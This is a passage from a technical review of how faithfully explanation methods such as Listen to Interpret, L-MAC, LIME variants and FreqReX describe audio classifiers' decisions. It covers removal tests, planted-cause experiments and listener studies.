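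A small drop doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, partly because when a classifier is very confident, softmax can turn a large change in score into a small change in probability. If the alarm has a score of 12 and each of the other 49 classes has a score of 0, the alarm's probability is 99.97 per cent. If the alarm's score falls by a third, to 8, its probability is still 98.4 per cent, so the measured drop is only 0.016. Reporting the changes in both score and probability would avoid this problem.

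Redundancy has a similar effect. An alarm usually beeps at several frequencies, and one of them may be enough for the classifier to recognise it. If the dictionary has split the beep into three components and L2I removes one, the classifier can still recognise the alarm from the other two, although it used all three on the original clip. This would help explain why the drop grows so much as the threshold falls and L2I removes more components.

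### Why random removal is a weak comparison

A component's relevance depends on its activation as well as its weight, so for a given positive weight, a louder component is more relevant. A nearly silent component has almost no relevance, whatever its weight. The components that L2I selects are therefore likely to be among the louder ones in the recording.

The comparison removes randomly chosen components that L2I did not select, and many of these may be nearly silent in the clip. Suppose ten of the 100 components make up 90 per cent of the sound in a clip, and the other 90 share the remaining 10 per cent equally. If L2I selects the ten loud ones, removing them deletes 90 per cent of the sound, while removing ten of the others at random deletes about 1 per cent. The classifier's output would probably change much more after the larger deletion, even if the interpreter's weights had nothing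 to do with how the classifier works.

So a median drop of less than 0.0001 for random removal shows mainly that the classifier tolerates the loss of components with little relevance. A stricter comparison would ignore the weights and remove the same number of components, loudest first. If L2I's selection lowered the probability more than that removal did, the weights would contain information about the classifier. Another option is to choose components at random but match the total energy that L2I removes.

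A matched comparison would also help with the artefacts that removal can introduce, which Parekh and colleagues warn may affect the classifier's output unpredictably. For example, because L2I's mask divides logarithmic values, deleting a component can take away much more of a loud cell than the component's share. Removing near-silent components hardly changes the recording, so it doesn't test how the classifier reacts to such damage. Removing equally loud but supposedly irrelevant components would do similar damage, so any further drop from removing L2I's selection would be better evidence that the classifier relies on that selection.

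### L-MAC, a mask trained on the classifier's reaction

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* describes L-MAC, a method that, unlike L2I, passes its explanations through the classifier during training. Like L2I, L-MAC trains a second network on the hidden layers of a frozen classifier. This network, called the decoder, has no dictionary of sounds and produces a mask $M$ that marks which cells of the full-resolution spectrogram $X$ to keep. L-MAC combines the kept cells with the phases of the original recording to produce the sound that the listener hears.

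During training, the classifier processes both the kept part, $M \odot X$, and the part left over, $(1-M) \odot X$, after a conversion to the features it normally receives. The decoder minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(M \odot X),\, \hat y\big) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f((1-M) \odot X),\, \hat y\big) \;+\; \lambda_s \lVert M \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class that the classifier predicted for the whole recording, whether or not it is correct, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives $\hat y$ a low probability. The first term rewards masks that keep enough sound for the classifier to predict $\hat y$ again. The second rewards masks for which the remaining sound is not enough to produce that prediction, and the third rewards small masks. If $M$ kept the entire recording, the first term would be low but the third would be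 high.

An optional second stage of training adds a term that keeps the masked spectrogram closer to the original, so the result sounds better. It applies only to clips whose mask already resembles the loud parts of the spectrogram, because applying it to other clips could make their masks less faithful.

Unlike L2I, L-MAC doesn't divide its explanation into components. It produces one sound for each decision, so if that sound contains a beep and a bark, the method doesn't show which influenced the classifier more. But it doesn't depend on a dictionary containing the right spectra or on a linear layer approximating the classifier.

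The two classification terms in its loss correspond to two tests of an explanation. One test, used by Parekh and colleagues, is to delete the named sound and check whether the classifier's decision changes. The other is to give the classifier only the named sound and check whether it makes the same decision. An invented example shows why both are useful. A recording contains beeping and barking, the classifier reports an alarm, and the explanation is the beep.

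| What the classifier responds to | Beep deleted | Beep alone |
|---|---|---|
| Beeping | No alarm | Alarm |
| Beeping or barking, either is enough | Alarm | Alarm |
| Beeping and barking together | No alarm | No alarm |
| Barking | Alarm | No alarm |

Deleting the beep gives the same result whether either sound is enough or the classifier needs only the bark. Playing the beep alone gives the same result whether the classifier needs both sounds or only the bark. Together, the two tests distinguish these three cases and the fourth, in which it needs only the beep, as long as editing the audio doesn't itself affect the classifier's output.

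### L-MAC and L2I on the same recordings

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* compares explanation methods on ESC-50 clips mixed with recorded background noise. The researchers trained CNN14, a 12-layer convolutional classifier, on three of the five folds, and it correctly classified 75 to 78 per cent of the clips in the other two. They then trained L-MAC and their own implementation of L2I to explain this classifier. They also tested several saliency methods, including GradCAM, which combines the classifier's feature maps into a map of the regions that favour a class.

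In a harder version, they mixed pairs of ESC-50 clips, which the explanation methods had not been trained on. The table gives the share of clips for which the classifier predicts the same class from the explanation alone, and the average drop in its output for that class when the explanation is removed. The L2I results on the noisy clips use a relevance threshold of 0.2, the best of the four they tried.

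| Method | Noisy clips: class survives | Noisy clips: drop | Mixtures: class survives | Mixtures: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 42% | 0.20 | 81% | 0.39 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 0.17 | see below | 0.25 |
| L2I | 15% | 0.11 | 35% | 0.20 |

When given only the other saliency methods' explanations of the noisy clips, the classifier repeated its original decision just 5 to 13 per cent of the time. L2I did slightly better, at fewer than one noisy clip in six, but was well behind GradCAM and L-MAC.

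For GradCAM on the mixtures, the published share of surviving classes is zero. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the classifier's confidence rose on 14 per cent of the same clips when it was given only the explanation.

The results for noisy clips may also be on a different scale from those for mixtures. The researchers measured how widely each explanation spreads over the spectrogram. For L2I, this value was 5.5 on the noisy clips and 11.0 on the mixtures, and it roughly doubled for most of the other methods too. A change of background is unlikely to double the spread for so many different methods, so the difference may come from the calculation. If the same factor of two also halved the shares of 42, 33 and 15 per cent, the correct values would be about 84, 66 and 30. The order of the methods would stay the same, but the noisy clips would no longer appear harder than the mixtures.

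When L2I's threshold was raised from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of cases in which the classifier kept its original decision, given only the explanation, fell from 15 to 2 per cent. Yet the classifier's average loss of confidence on the same input improved from 12.8 to 3.2. Explanations that so rarely lead to the original decision should cause a large loss of confidence. The measures of spread and concentration also shrank towards zero, which suggests that many explanations were empty and were counted in the average as a loss of zero. If so, the apparent improvement is an artefact of the scoring.

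Empty explanations would be surprising because, as Parekh and colleagues define relevance, the component with the largest contribution has a relevance of 1 if that contribution is positive, so it passes any threshold below 1. An explanation at a threshold of 0.8 can be empty only if the largest contribution counts against the predicted class. If this happened often, the interpreter in this comparison imitated the classifier poorly or worked differently from the original. The researchers had adapted existing L2I code to a new classifier, so L2I's low scores may partly reflect the adaptation. For a fair test, they would also need to report how often this interpreter agreed with the classifier.

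### An advantage built into the comparison

L-MAC is trained for almost exactly what the comparison measures. The first term of its loss is low when the classifier still predicts the class from the explanation alone, and the second is low when removing the explanation lowers the probability of that class. L2I is trained to agree with the classifier and to reconstruct the spectrogram well, which are only indirectly related to these results. L-MAC's lead on new clips shows that its training works, but it is weaker evidence that L-MAC has found the sounds the classifier originally relied on.

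A decoder could also pass both tests without finding these sounds. White noise has energy in every cell of the spectrogram, so a mask can cut almost any pattern out of it. The decoder takes the classifier's hidden activations as input, and these largely reveal the decision. It could learn to cut out a pattern typical of "alarm" whenever the activations indicate that class. The classifier would then classify the explanation as "alarm", even if something else had led to the original decision.

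L-MAC's results on clips mixed with white noise are compatible with this, though they don't prove it. The classifier was right on only 38.6 per cent of these clips, yet it assigned the same class to the recording and to L-MAC's explanation on 86 per cent of them. On 84 per cent, it was more confident about the explanation than about the whole recording. L-MAC may instead have removed noise that had made the classifier unsure. To distinguish these possibilities, one could set the decoder to support a class that the classifier had not chosen and check how often it succeeds on pure noise.

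When the researchers mixed the clips with speech, L-MAC's masks had an average value of 0.05, where 1 would mean keeping everything. Deleting L-MAC's explanation still lowered the classifier's output by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.35 for deleting the entire recording. Deleting GradCAM's explanation lowered it by 0.28, with an average mask value of 0.22, and deleting L2I's lowered it by 0.15, with an average mask value of 0.16. L2I kept three times as much of the spectrogram as L-MAC but, according to this test, missed much of what the classifier used.

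L-MAC's lead over GradCAM is less clear on UrbanSound8K, another collection of city sounds. On mixtures of two clips, the classifier predicted the same class from 86 per cent of GradCAM's explanations and 85 per cent of L-MAC's. On mixtures with speech, the figures were 91 per cent for GradCAM and 86 per cent for L-MAC. GradCAM's masks were more than twice as large in both cases, which makes it easier to preserve the class. L2I reached 38 per cent on mixtures of two clips and 27 per cent on mixtures with speech.

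In one of two further checks on L-MAC, the researchers deleted the spectrogram cells it had marked as most important and trained a new classifier on the edited spectrograms. Accuracy fell faster than it did after random deletions. Unfamiliar gaps can't explain the fall, because the new classifier had learned from edited recordings. The result shows that the deleted cells help to recognise the classes, but it doesn't show that the original classifier used them.

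The other check replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. L-MAC's masks soon lost their original focus, while GradCAM's barely changed. GradCAM's stability is a bad sign, because an explanation should depend on what the classifier has learned. L-MAC's pass is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because its decoder was trained on the original classifier's activations, and random weights produce very different ones. Its masks would probably change even if they had been unfaithful from the start.

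### Classifiers without a fixed list of classes

L2I and L-MAC need a fixed list of classes, which some newer classifiers don't have. CLAP, for instance, is a pair of networks trained on sounds and their written descriptions. One network turns a recording into a list of numbers $a$, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar if the text describes the recording. To classify a sound, a user writes a text for each possible class, such as "this is the sound of a cat", and CLAP picks the class $j$ whose list $t_j$ has the highest similarity $t_j^\top a$. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLAP needs no training examples for these classes.

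Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers*, extend L-MAC to such systems. Their decoder receives the text as well as the activations for the recording. Its training minimises the difference between two similarities, one for the whole recording and one for the masked recording:

$$\big|\, t^\top f(X) - t^\top f(M \odot X) \,\big|$$

Further loss terms favour masks that are small and that differ between texts. For every recording, the decoder is trained on both matching and non-matching texts, so it also has to preserve low similarities. When Paissan and colleagues asked for an explanation of "glass breaking" in a recording of a cat, the mask was almost empty. GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, highlighted the same regions for "cat" and "glass breaking".

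On ESC-50, which was not used to train the decoder, CLAP gave 90 per cent of the method's explanations the same class as the original audio, compared with 84 per cent of those from GradCAM++. These figures are for masks on the full-resolution spectrogram, which can be played back.

In the removal test, deleting the explanation lowered the probability by 0.78 or 0.79 for every method compared. This is strange for SmoothGrad, a saliency method whose masks had an average value of 0.0001, because deleting its explanation should have left the recording almost unchanged. When Paissan and colleagues applied the masks to the mel spectrogram instead, the drop for SmoothGrad was 0.02, compared with about 0.5 for their own method and GradCAM++.

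The most likely reason is that some step in editing or converting the full-resolution spectrogram disturbs CLAP, whatever the mask contains. If so, the drop of 0.78 is not evidence about the explanations. A simple control would be to run a recording through the whole procedure with an empty mask. Nothing is deleted, so any change in the probability would reveal a fault in the procedure. L2I's removal test would benefit from the same control.

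### Changing one frequency out of 240,000

Even a technically perfect edit can have effects that are hard to interpret. In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) present FreqReX, a program that looks for the smallest set of frequencies that leads a classifier to its decision. FreqReX applies the Fourier transform to an entire recording instead of short frames, so a 30-second piece of music consists of about 240,000 frequencies, each a steady tone that lasts from beginning to end. The program needs no access to the classifier's hidden layers, because it works by editing the recording and observing the output.

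Kelly and Chockler call a set of frequencies sufficient if the classifier outputs the original class when given only this set, and no smaller set within it is enough. They call a sufficient set necessary if removing it from the recording also changes the classifier's decision. An explanation that is necessary in their sense must therefore pass both the deletion test and the test of playing it alone.

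Testing every possible set of frequencies would take too long, so FreqReX splits the frequencies into groups, runs the classifier on combinations of groups, and divides the groups that matter into smaller ones. It uses the results to estimate how much each frequency contributes, then rebuilds the recording, starting with the frequencies that contribute most, until the classifier returns to its original decision. To rule out a chance match, the decision must stay the same over several further additions, with at least half of the original confidence.

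They applied FreqReX to five networks that recognise musical genres and three that recognise emotions in singing. Some genres required very few frequencies. Depending on the network, between 0.1 and 2.2 per cent were enough for "classical", while "rock" required between 11 and 40 per cent. When they added together the sufficient sounds from all 99 correctly classified classical pieces, three of the five genre networks still classified the result as "classical", although to a person these combinations did not sound like any particular genre.

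The networks' decisions were also easy to change. Kelly and Chockler altered the strength of the most important frequencies, one after another, until the decision changed. They report that changing a single frequency was enough 58 per cent of the time. In their detailed results, this is the figure for one of the eight networks, and the others range from 9 to 79 per cent. They discuss the 79 per cent as a share of the successful attempts, so the share of all recordings would be somewhat lower. Some of the changes were too small to hear. Many of the smallest, made within short frames, disappeared when Kelly and Chockler saved the result as an ordinary audio file, because the format rounds the numbers.

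This weakens the usual interpretation of a removal test. When L2I deletes a beep, it changes thousands of cells in the spectrogram. If the classifier then stops reporting an alarm, the cause may be the removal of the beep as a person hears it. But it may also be the removal of a faint tone that happened to be in the same component, or a slight change at a frequency unrelated to alarms. The deletion caused the new decision in all these cases, but "the monitor heard the alarm" would be a good explanation only in the first.

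How far this applies to L2I is uncertain. FreqReX searches for the frequencies a network is most sensitive to, whereas L2I selects components without testing them on the classifier, and a typical edit is much less disruptive than the worst one. The eight networks also differ from the L2I classifier and perform other tasks. A developer could test how fragile a result is by repeating the deletion with, for example, slightly different masks or another background. If the alarm's probability fell every time, a single sensitive frequency would be an unlikely cause.

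### Playing one classifier's explanation to another

In a second study, *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) tested whether a sound that is sufficient for one network is also sufficient for others. They used 13 networks for three tasks: recognising genres, recognising emotions in speech and telling real voices from fake ones. For genres, the other networks accepted a sufficient sound about 26 per cent of the time. The rates for the other tasks varied much more. Some networks rarely accepted the sounds that were sufficient for others, and the others rarely accepted theirs, although they were all similar in size and overall performance.

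The rate may be low because the networks rely on different features of the music, or because the sufficient sounds exploit peculiarities of a single network that don't affect how it classifies ordinary music. Kelly and Chockler point out that sounds edited this way differ from what the networks have learned to classify, as do the inputs in any method that hides part of a recording. They also warn that a sufficient sound may not explain how a network reached its decision, because a recording usually contains several such sounds. If the beep and the bark are each enough for an alarm, finding the beep doesn't rule out that the bark was decisive.

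This warning also applies to L-MAC's result that the classifier predicts the same class from 81 per cent of its explanations for mixtures. These sounds are enough for the classifier, but other parts of the recordings might also have been enough. Deleting the explanation helps to check for this, because a second sufficient sound would remain in the recording and keep the probability of the class high.

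An explanation would not be more faithful either if many other classifiers gave it the same label. Almost any good classifier will recognise a clean alarm sound, even if the monitor at home had reacted to the dog.

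## Tests in which the cause of the decision is known

With ordinary recordings, nobody knows which sound caused a classifier's decision, so developers can't check an explanation against the true cause. They can if they deliberately train the classifier to rely on a particular sound. For example, if the house monitor has learned to report an alarm whenever a dog barks and to miss alarms without barking, an explanation that plays a clean alarm is wrong, however convincing it sounds.

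Researchers have planted causes in training data, altered recordings in known ways, and used annotations of when each sound occurs. Most of this work tests methods other than L2I, many of which derive from LIME.

### Switching parts of a recording on and off

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to a classifier's hidden layers. It divides the input into parts, makes many versions with some of the parts switched off, and records the classifier's output for each version. It then fits a linear model to these outputs:

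$$g(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and the weight $w_i$ is the importance of that part. Versions count more in the fit if they keep more of the original. LIME fits a new model for every recording, whereas L2I trains one interpreter for all of them.

In an invented example, the monitor's output is 0.9 if a recording contains a beep or a bark and 0.1 if it contains neither. A recording with both sounds has four versions, because each sound can be kept or deleted. If all four count equally, the best linear model has $b = 0.3$ and a weight of 0.4 for each sound. Trying the combinations helps because deleting only the beep would leave the output at 0.9 and make the beep look irrelevant. But if the output were 0.9 only when both sounds were present and 0.1 otherwise, the weights would still be 0.4 each and only $b$ would differ.

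SLIME, or SoundLIME, applies LIME to spectrograms divided into blocks of time, frequency, or both. These blocks ignore the boundaries between sounds, so one block may contain parts of both the alarm and the bark. It is also unclear what should replace a block that is switched off. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) shows that this choice affects SLIME's explanations of a network that detects singing. In its tests, the average magnitude of the spectrogram was the best replacement for explanations in time.

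For its parts, audioLIME uses sources such as drums, bass and piano, which a trained system separates, so the recording still sounds like music when some are removed. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) used four to six sources, which give only 16 to 64 combinations. The program could test every combination, so repeating the calculation gives the same explanation. An earlier variant of LIME for music had about 300 parts and needed 50,000 sampled versions per explanation.

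### A classifier trained to rely on drums

To test audioLIME, Haunschmid and colleagues deliberately trained bad classifiers. They mixed songs themselves from Slakh2100, which has a separate track for every instrument, so they knew which instruments each clip contained. The networks had to tell guitar from piano in two-second excerpts. In the training clips, drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. One version of the data also included bass, and another included bass and strings.

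In the version with bass, the networks classified 99.9 per cent of new clips correctly when the pairing was the same, but only 12.6 per cent when drums accompanied the piano instead. In the version with strings, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 4.6 per cent. The networks had clearly learned to recognise drums. This check matters as much as planting the cause, because a classifier might ignore the planted cause.

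audioLIME gave drums the largest weight in 99.4 to 100 per cent of the cases in which the networks heard a piano with drums and answered "guitar". A random choice among four to six sources would pick the drums about a fifth of the time. The result hardly changed when Haunschmid and colleagues replaced the separated sources with the original tracks, so errors in separation did little harm. But drums are easy to tell from a piano, and the planted cause was itself one of the parts that audioLIME could choose.

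The reversed test also included guitars without drums, and the networks classified most of these as pianos, probably because the drums were missing. Methods that explain a decision by playing part of the recording, including L2I, can't play a sound that isn't there.

Haunschmid and colleagues also ran a sanity check on ten untrained networks with random weights, using one excerpt from each test song. LIME returns weights for any classifier, trained or not, so a single explanation is weak evidence, and they looked instead at which source ranked highest across all the songs. The preference for drums disappeared and the choices looked random. They show this only as a plot, without a summary statistic, but it makes it less likely that audioLIME picks drums simply because they are loud.

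Nobody knows in advance what causes an ordinary music tagger's decisions. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *audioLIME*, gave two taggers only the highest-ranked parts of 100 songs and checked whether the top tag stayed the same. The tag stayed the same more often with audioLIME's parts than with the same number of SLIME's parts or of random parts with positive weights. However, the comparison did not equalise the amount of sound in the parts.

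In six hip-hop songs, the vocals contributed most to a third tagger's "hip-hop" tag. Haunschmid and colleagues admit that audioLIME cannot show which aspect of the voice mattered. It could have been the rhythm of the rapping, the timbre, or an effect added in the studio. They also recall a successful genre classifier that benefited from information below 20 hertz, which people can't hear. If that information were in the bass track, audioLIME might correctly identify the bass, but a listener still couldn't tell what the classifier was using.

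### What a separator and a dictionary can name

A trained separator labels its parts, so the explanation can use names such as "drums" that a listener doesn't need to interpret further. It has labels only for the types of source it was trained on. A music separator given a recording from the house has no output for an alarm, so the beeps will go into whichever outputs fit them best. Haunschmid and colleagues acknowledge that separators handle only a limited number of source types and may introduce artefacts. They suggest that suitable separators would extend audioLIME to speech and other acoustic scenes.

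The components of an NMF dictionary have no names, but they can represent parts of a source. If the monitor relied on only one tone of a two-tone alarm, L2I could in principle play that tone alone, while audioLIME with an "alarm" source could only play both. This is a small step towards naming an aspect of a sound, but it works only for aspects with their own fixed spectrum, which excludes rhythm and melody.

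Researchers plant a known cause by making sounds always occur together in the training data, and this is where the two approaches differ most. audioLIME's separator learns from other data, in which drums and guitars are on separate tracks, so it can separate them even if they always occur together in the classifier's training recordings. L2I learns its dictionary from those recordings, which may not determine the spectra of sounds that always coincide. audioLIME's near-perfect score on the drums is therefore weak evidence of how L2I would do on the same test.

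### A singing detector with known errors

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, planted causes in recordings instead of in training data. They used a network that detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. They made slight changes to excerpts from 16 songs, meant to be unnoticeable to a human listener, until the network's classification changed. Subtracting the original excerpt from the altered one gives the exact change that caused the new classification.

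Praher and colleagues then used LIME to explain the wrong answers. LIME divided each excerpt into 20 blocks, five steps in time by four in frequency, and ran the network on 8,192 versions of the excerpt. To check an explanation, they added to the original excerpt only the part of the change that lay in LIME's three highest-ranked blocks. If LIME had found the cause, this should often have been enough to reproduce the error.

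The changes in the blocks LIME selected were enough to reproduce the error in 21 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the direction of the error and on whether Praher and colleagues had altered the waveform or the spectrogram. A low figure alone is weak evidence against LIME's selection, since some changes may work only as a whole. Praher and colleagues therefore also chose blocks by the size of the change in them, which reproduced the error more often than LIME's ranking did for almost any number of blocks. The table compares the results of using all the blocks to which LIME gave a positive weight with those of using the same number of blocks chosen by size of change.

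| Error and what they altered | Blocks chosen by LIME | Blocks chosen by size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Singing reported where there was none, waveform | 86% | 99% |
| Singing reported where there was none, spectrogram | 91% | 98% |
| Singing missed, waveform | 49% | 74% |
| Singing missed, spectrogram | 44% | 55% |

Nobody could choose blocks by size in practice, because that requires knowing the change. But the comparison shows that LIME missed better selections.

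A change spread over the whole spectrogram might be unfairly hard to find, so Praher and colleagues also tested excerpts in which changing a single block was enough to cause the error. LIME ranked that block first in less than half of them. Guessing among 20 blocks would succeed 5 per cent of the time, so LIME's rankings probably carried some information about the cause, but they were not reliable. LIME did find the cause when the researchers drew conspicuous shapes on the spectrogram, so that test alone would have made it seem reliable.

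LIME may fail partly because of how the test defines a cause. Suppose a guitar solo brings the detector's output to 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.51, and a faint change adds another 0.05. The change explains why the answer flipped. But LIME compares the altered excerpt with versions in which whole blocks are missing, so it can correctly find that the guitar contributes more to the output than the change does, and the test would count this as an error. The test is about what changed the answer to singing, but a user of the detector normally wants to know what in the excerpt counts towards singing.

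Praher and colleagues also examined how closely LIME's linear model matched the network's outputs. The match was only slightly better when LIME had found the altered block than when it had not, and the two ranges overlapped heavily, so a user could not have used this score to tell right explanations from wrong ones. L2I's fidelity score may have the same weakness, because it also measures only how well an imitation matches the classifier's output.

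The percentages don't carry over to L2I. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs and chooses among rectangular blocks, whereas L2I uses the hidden layers, which the change also affects. This could make L2I's explanations more or less accurate. Its dictionary is probably a handicap, because a faint change scattered over many frequencies resembles none of the learned spectra. At best, L2I's output would be the guitar sound with an inaudible trace of the real cause. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) found in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* that the explanations from some other methods can be altered substantially while the classifier's predictions stay the same.

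### Event times in place of the true explanation

Using annotations takes less work than planting a cause. If a classifier detects dogs and an annotator has marked when the dog barks, a good explanation should presumably point to those moments. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark on this idea. It covers speech, music and dog sounds in AudioSet clips, the word "little" in audiobooks, and the number of bass-drum hits in artificial drum sequences.

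The methods in the benchmark work like LIME with segments of 100 milliseconds. They silence some segments or replace them with noise, run the classifier on 3,000 altered versions of the recording, and fit a simpler model to the outputs. The researchers compared two kinds of linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent rules such as "either sound is enough". The score is the probability that a random segment inside the event is given more importance than a random segment outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect explanation scores 1.

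The random forest was the best model on every dataset. For the word "little", every method scored almost 1. Scores for the drums were lower at first, partly because the annotations included the nearly silent end of each hit. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second, the best method scored close to 1, and the methods ranked in the same order. Whether silence or noise worked better depended on the dataset.

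They also ran a removal test, which ranked the methods quite differently. On the drums, SHAP, one of the linear methods, ranked best in the removal test and worst when judged by event times. L2I's evidence of faithfulness comes from a removal test, so this disagreement is a reason not to rely on that evidence alone.

Event times have their own weakness, because they show where the named sound is and not what the classifier used. Bolaños and colleagues included only clips that the classifier got right, but it may have relied on another sound in the clip. If it recognised dogs by the jingle of a lead before the bark, a faithful explanation would point to the jingle and score lower. The benchmark is most convincing for the drum sequences and the spoken word, where little else in the recording could indicate the correct class.

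In a separate experiment, the same researchers added coughs from ESC-50 to every "happy" utterance in a set of emotional speech recordings, and to no others. The score for recognising "happy", measured on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, rose from 0.76 to 0.94, so the network had learned to use the coughs. The random forest's explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92. For one utterance, the researchers also explained the decision of a network trained without the coughs, and the most important moment was the word "great".

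The researchers inserted the coughs at random points, so many of them presumably overlap with speech. An explanation in time can mark the moment but can't identify which of two simultaneous sounds mattered. L2I is designed to separate such sounds, so it would be worth running the same test on it.

An explanation can point to the right sound without showing how the system used it. Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, studied five models that answer written questions about recordings, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. In 67 to 73 per cent of the wrong answers, the explanation gave the relevant sounds more importance than was proportionate to their length. Morais and colleagues call such explanations a diagnostic, not a causal account of the model's reasoning.

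### Shortcuts learned from real recordings

The coughs were added artificially, whereas Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used pairs of sounds that already occur together in AudioSet. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the second sound always accompanied the target and another on clips without the second sound. They then rated the moments in each clip by their importance to the classifier's decision and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models described what was left, and a language model condensed the descriptions into a few concepts for each class.

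The table covers the classifiers trained on data in which the two sounds always occurred together. Recall here is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected.

| Target and companion sound | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concept that exposes the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
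| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

Recall fell significantly for four of the pairs, which the researchers take as proof that those classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one, or any of these companion sounds for the classifiers trained without them. A method that only listed common sounds in the clips would have wrongly reported a clock for the dog classifier.

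The evidence for the wind shortcut is weaker than it looks in the table. The target clips with and without wind are different recordings, and the ones with wind seem to be easier, since the classifier trained without wind also did better on them, with a recall of 0.85 against 0.76. About half of the apparent effect may therefore not come from a shortcut. For liquid, the classifier trained without speech scored 0.83 on both sets, so that shortcut is much more certain.

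Wind is also a hard case for explanations that select moments in time. It blows before, during and after the birdsong, so no choice of moments can isolate it. A dictionary with a component for wind could isolate it. Bolaños and colleagues cite L2I but don't test it.

### Listen to Interpret on mixed recordings

Parekh and colleagues came closest to a test with a known cause when they corrupted test clips from one fold of ESC-50. They added either white noise at 0 decibels, which is as powerful as the clip itself, or a clip of another class. They did not retrain the classifier or the interpreter. In one example, a dog is mixed with a crying baby and the classifier predicts "dog". The explanation is almost entirely the dog, with a faint trace of the baby near the end. In another, the classifier predicts "rooster" and L2I's explanation is a crow nearly free of the noise. Parekh and colleagues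 regard this as a strong indication that the classifier relied on the rooster and not on the noise.

The examples show that L2I can pick a sound out of an unfamiliar mixture. But Parekh and colleagues knew only what the recording contained, not why the classifier made its decision. L2I learned its weights for "dog" from other clips, in which "dog" mostly went with barking. If some quirk of the baby's cry had made the classifier choose "dog" in this mixture, L2I would probably have played the same bark. The examples were also selected, so they don't show how often the explanations were less clean.

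In one clip, the classifier mistook a crying baby for a car horn, and L2I's explanation sounded like a car horn. A listener might guess that a steady, strident part of the cry resembles a horn. But components with positive weights for "car horn" tend to sound like horns, so L2I might extract something similar from any crying baby. One could check by asking L2I for a "car horn" explanation of cries that the classifier recognised correctly. If those explanations sounded just as much like horns, the resemblance would not be evidence of what caused the mistake.

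### An alarm that always comes with a hum

No one seems to have published a test with a planted cause for L2I or any other explanation method based on NMF. The experiments on drums and coughs suggest how to design one.

A researcher could train one classifier on clips in which every alarm recording, and no other, has an added refrigerator hum, keeping the alarms quiet so that the hum is the easier cue. A second classifier would learn from the same clips, but with the hum added to half the recordings of every class so that it doesn't help identify the class. The researcher would then check what each classifier had learned, using new clips with the alarm alone, the hum alone, both and neither. The explanations can be tested this way only if the first classifier reports alarms for the hum alone and misses alarms without it, while the second ignores the hum and detects alarms without it.

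Both classifiers then receive the same new clips of an alarm with the hum, and L2I explains each decision. Because the researcher mixed the clips, the magnitudes of the alarm, $A$, and of the hum, $N$, are known in every cell of the spectrogram. If $M$ is the fraction of each cell that L2I keeps in the playback, the share of hum in the explanation is approximately

$$q = \frac{\sum_{f,t} M_{ft} N_{ft}}{\sum_{f,t} M_{ft}\,(A_{ft} + N_{ft})}$$

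If the hum makes up 40 per cent of the recording, a good explanation might have a $q$ of 90 per cent for the first classifier and 10 per cent for the second. If $q$ were 10 per cent for both, L2I would be playing a clean alarm regardless of what the classifier used. The measure can be computed without listeners, and comparing the two classifiers helps reveal whether a method always favours the louder or more expected sound.

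A bad result could come from the interpreter or the dictionary, and varying the hum can show which. If the hum runs continuously, the dictionary can learn it from the pauses between beeps, so a false explanation would suggest that the interpreter is at fault. Further training on clips that contain only the alarm or only the hum might fix this without labels. If the hum instead switches on and off with the beeps, at a constant relative loudness, one component may hold both sounds. The explanation would then contain the same mixture for both classifiers, and only a dictionary learned from other recordings could help.

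A steady hum is an easy cue for NMF because its spectrum hardly changes. A harder test would imitate the cut frequency ranges that Piczak warns of in ESC-50 by removing everything above eight kilohertz from the alarm clips only. A classifier might then recognise alarms by their missing high frequencies, and L2I would have no sound to play to explain that cue.

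## Tests with human listeners

L2I gives its explanations as sound so that people can understand them. Only tests with listeners can show whether people do, and removal tests and tests with planted causes don't involve listeners. Parekh and colleagues ran one listening study of L2I, and the developers of L-MAC later ran another to compare the two methods. Both studies asked people to rate explanations.

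### Fifteen listeners and 36 street recordings

Parekh and colleagues chose 36 test recordings from SONYC-UST at random, five or six for each class. That covers seven classes, so they presumably left out the eighth, as they did when measuring agreement. Each of the 15 participants got ten of the recordings. Each recording came with the name of a class that the classifier had detected in it and two explanations, one from L2I and one from SLIME, the variant of LIME that switches blocks of a recording on and off. Participants rated each explanation from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the part of the recording that belonged to the named class. Before starting, they practised on an example and adjusted the volume.

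| Class | Preferred method | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Music | L2I | below 0.005 |
| Dog | L2I | below 0.05 |
| Alert signals | L2I | below 0.1 |
| Machinery impact | SLIME | below 0.05 |
| The other classes | No clear preference | not given |

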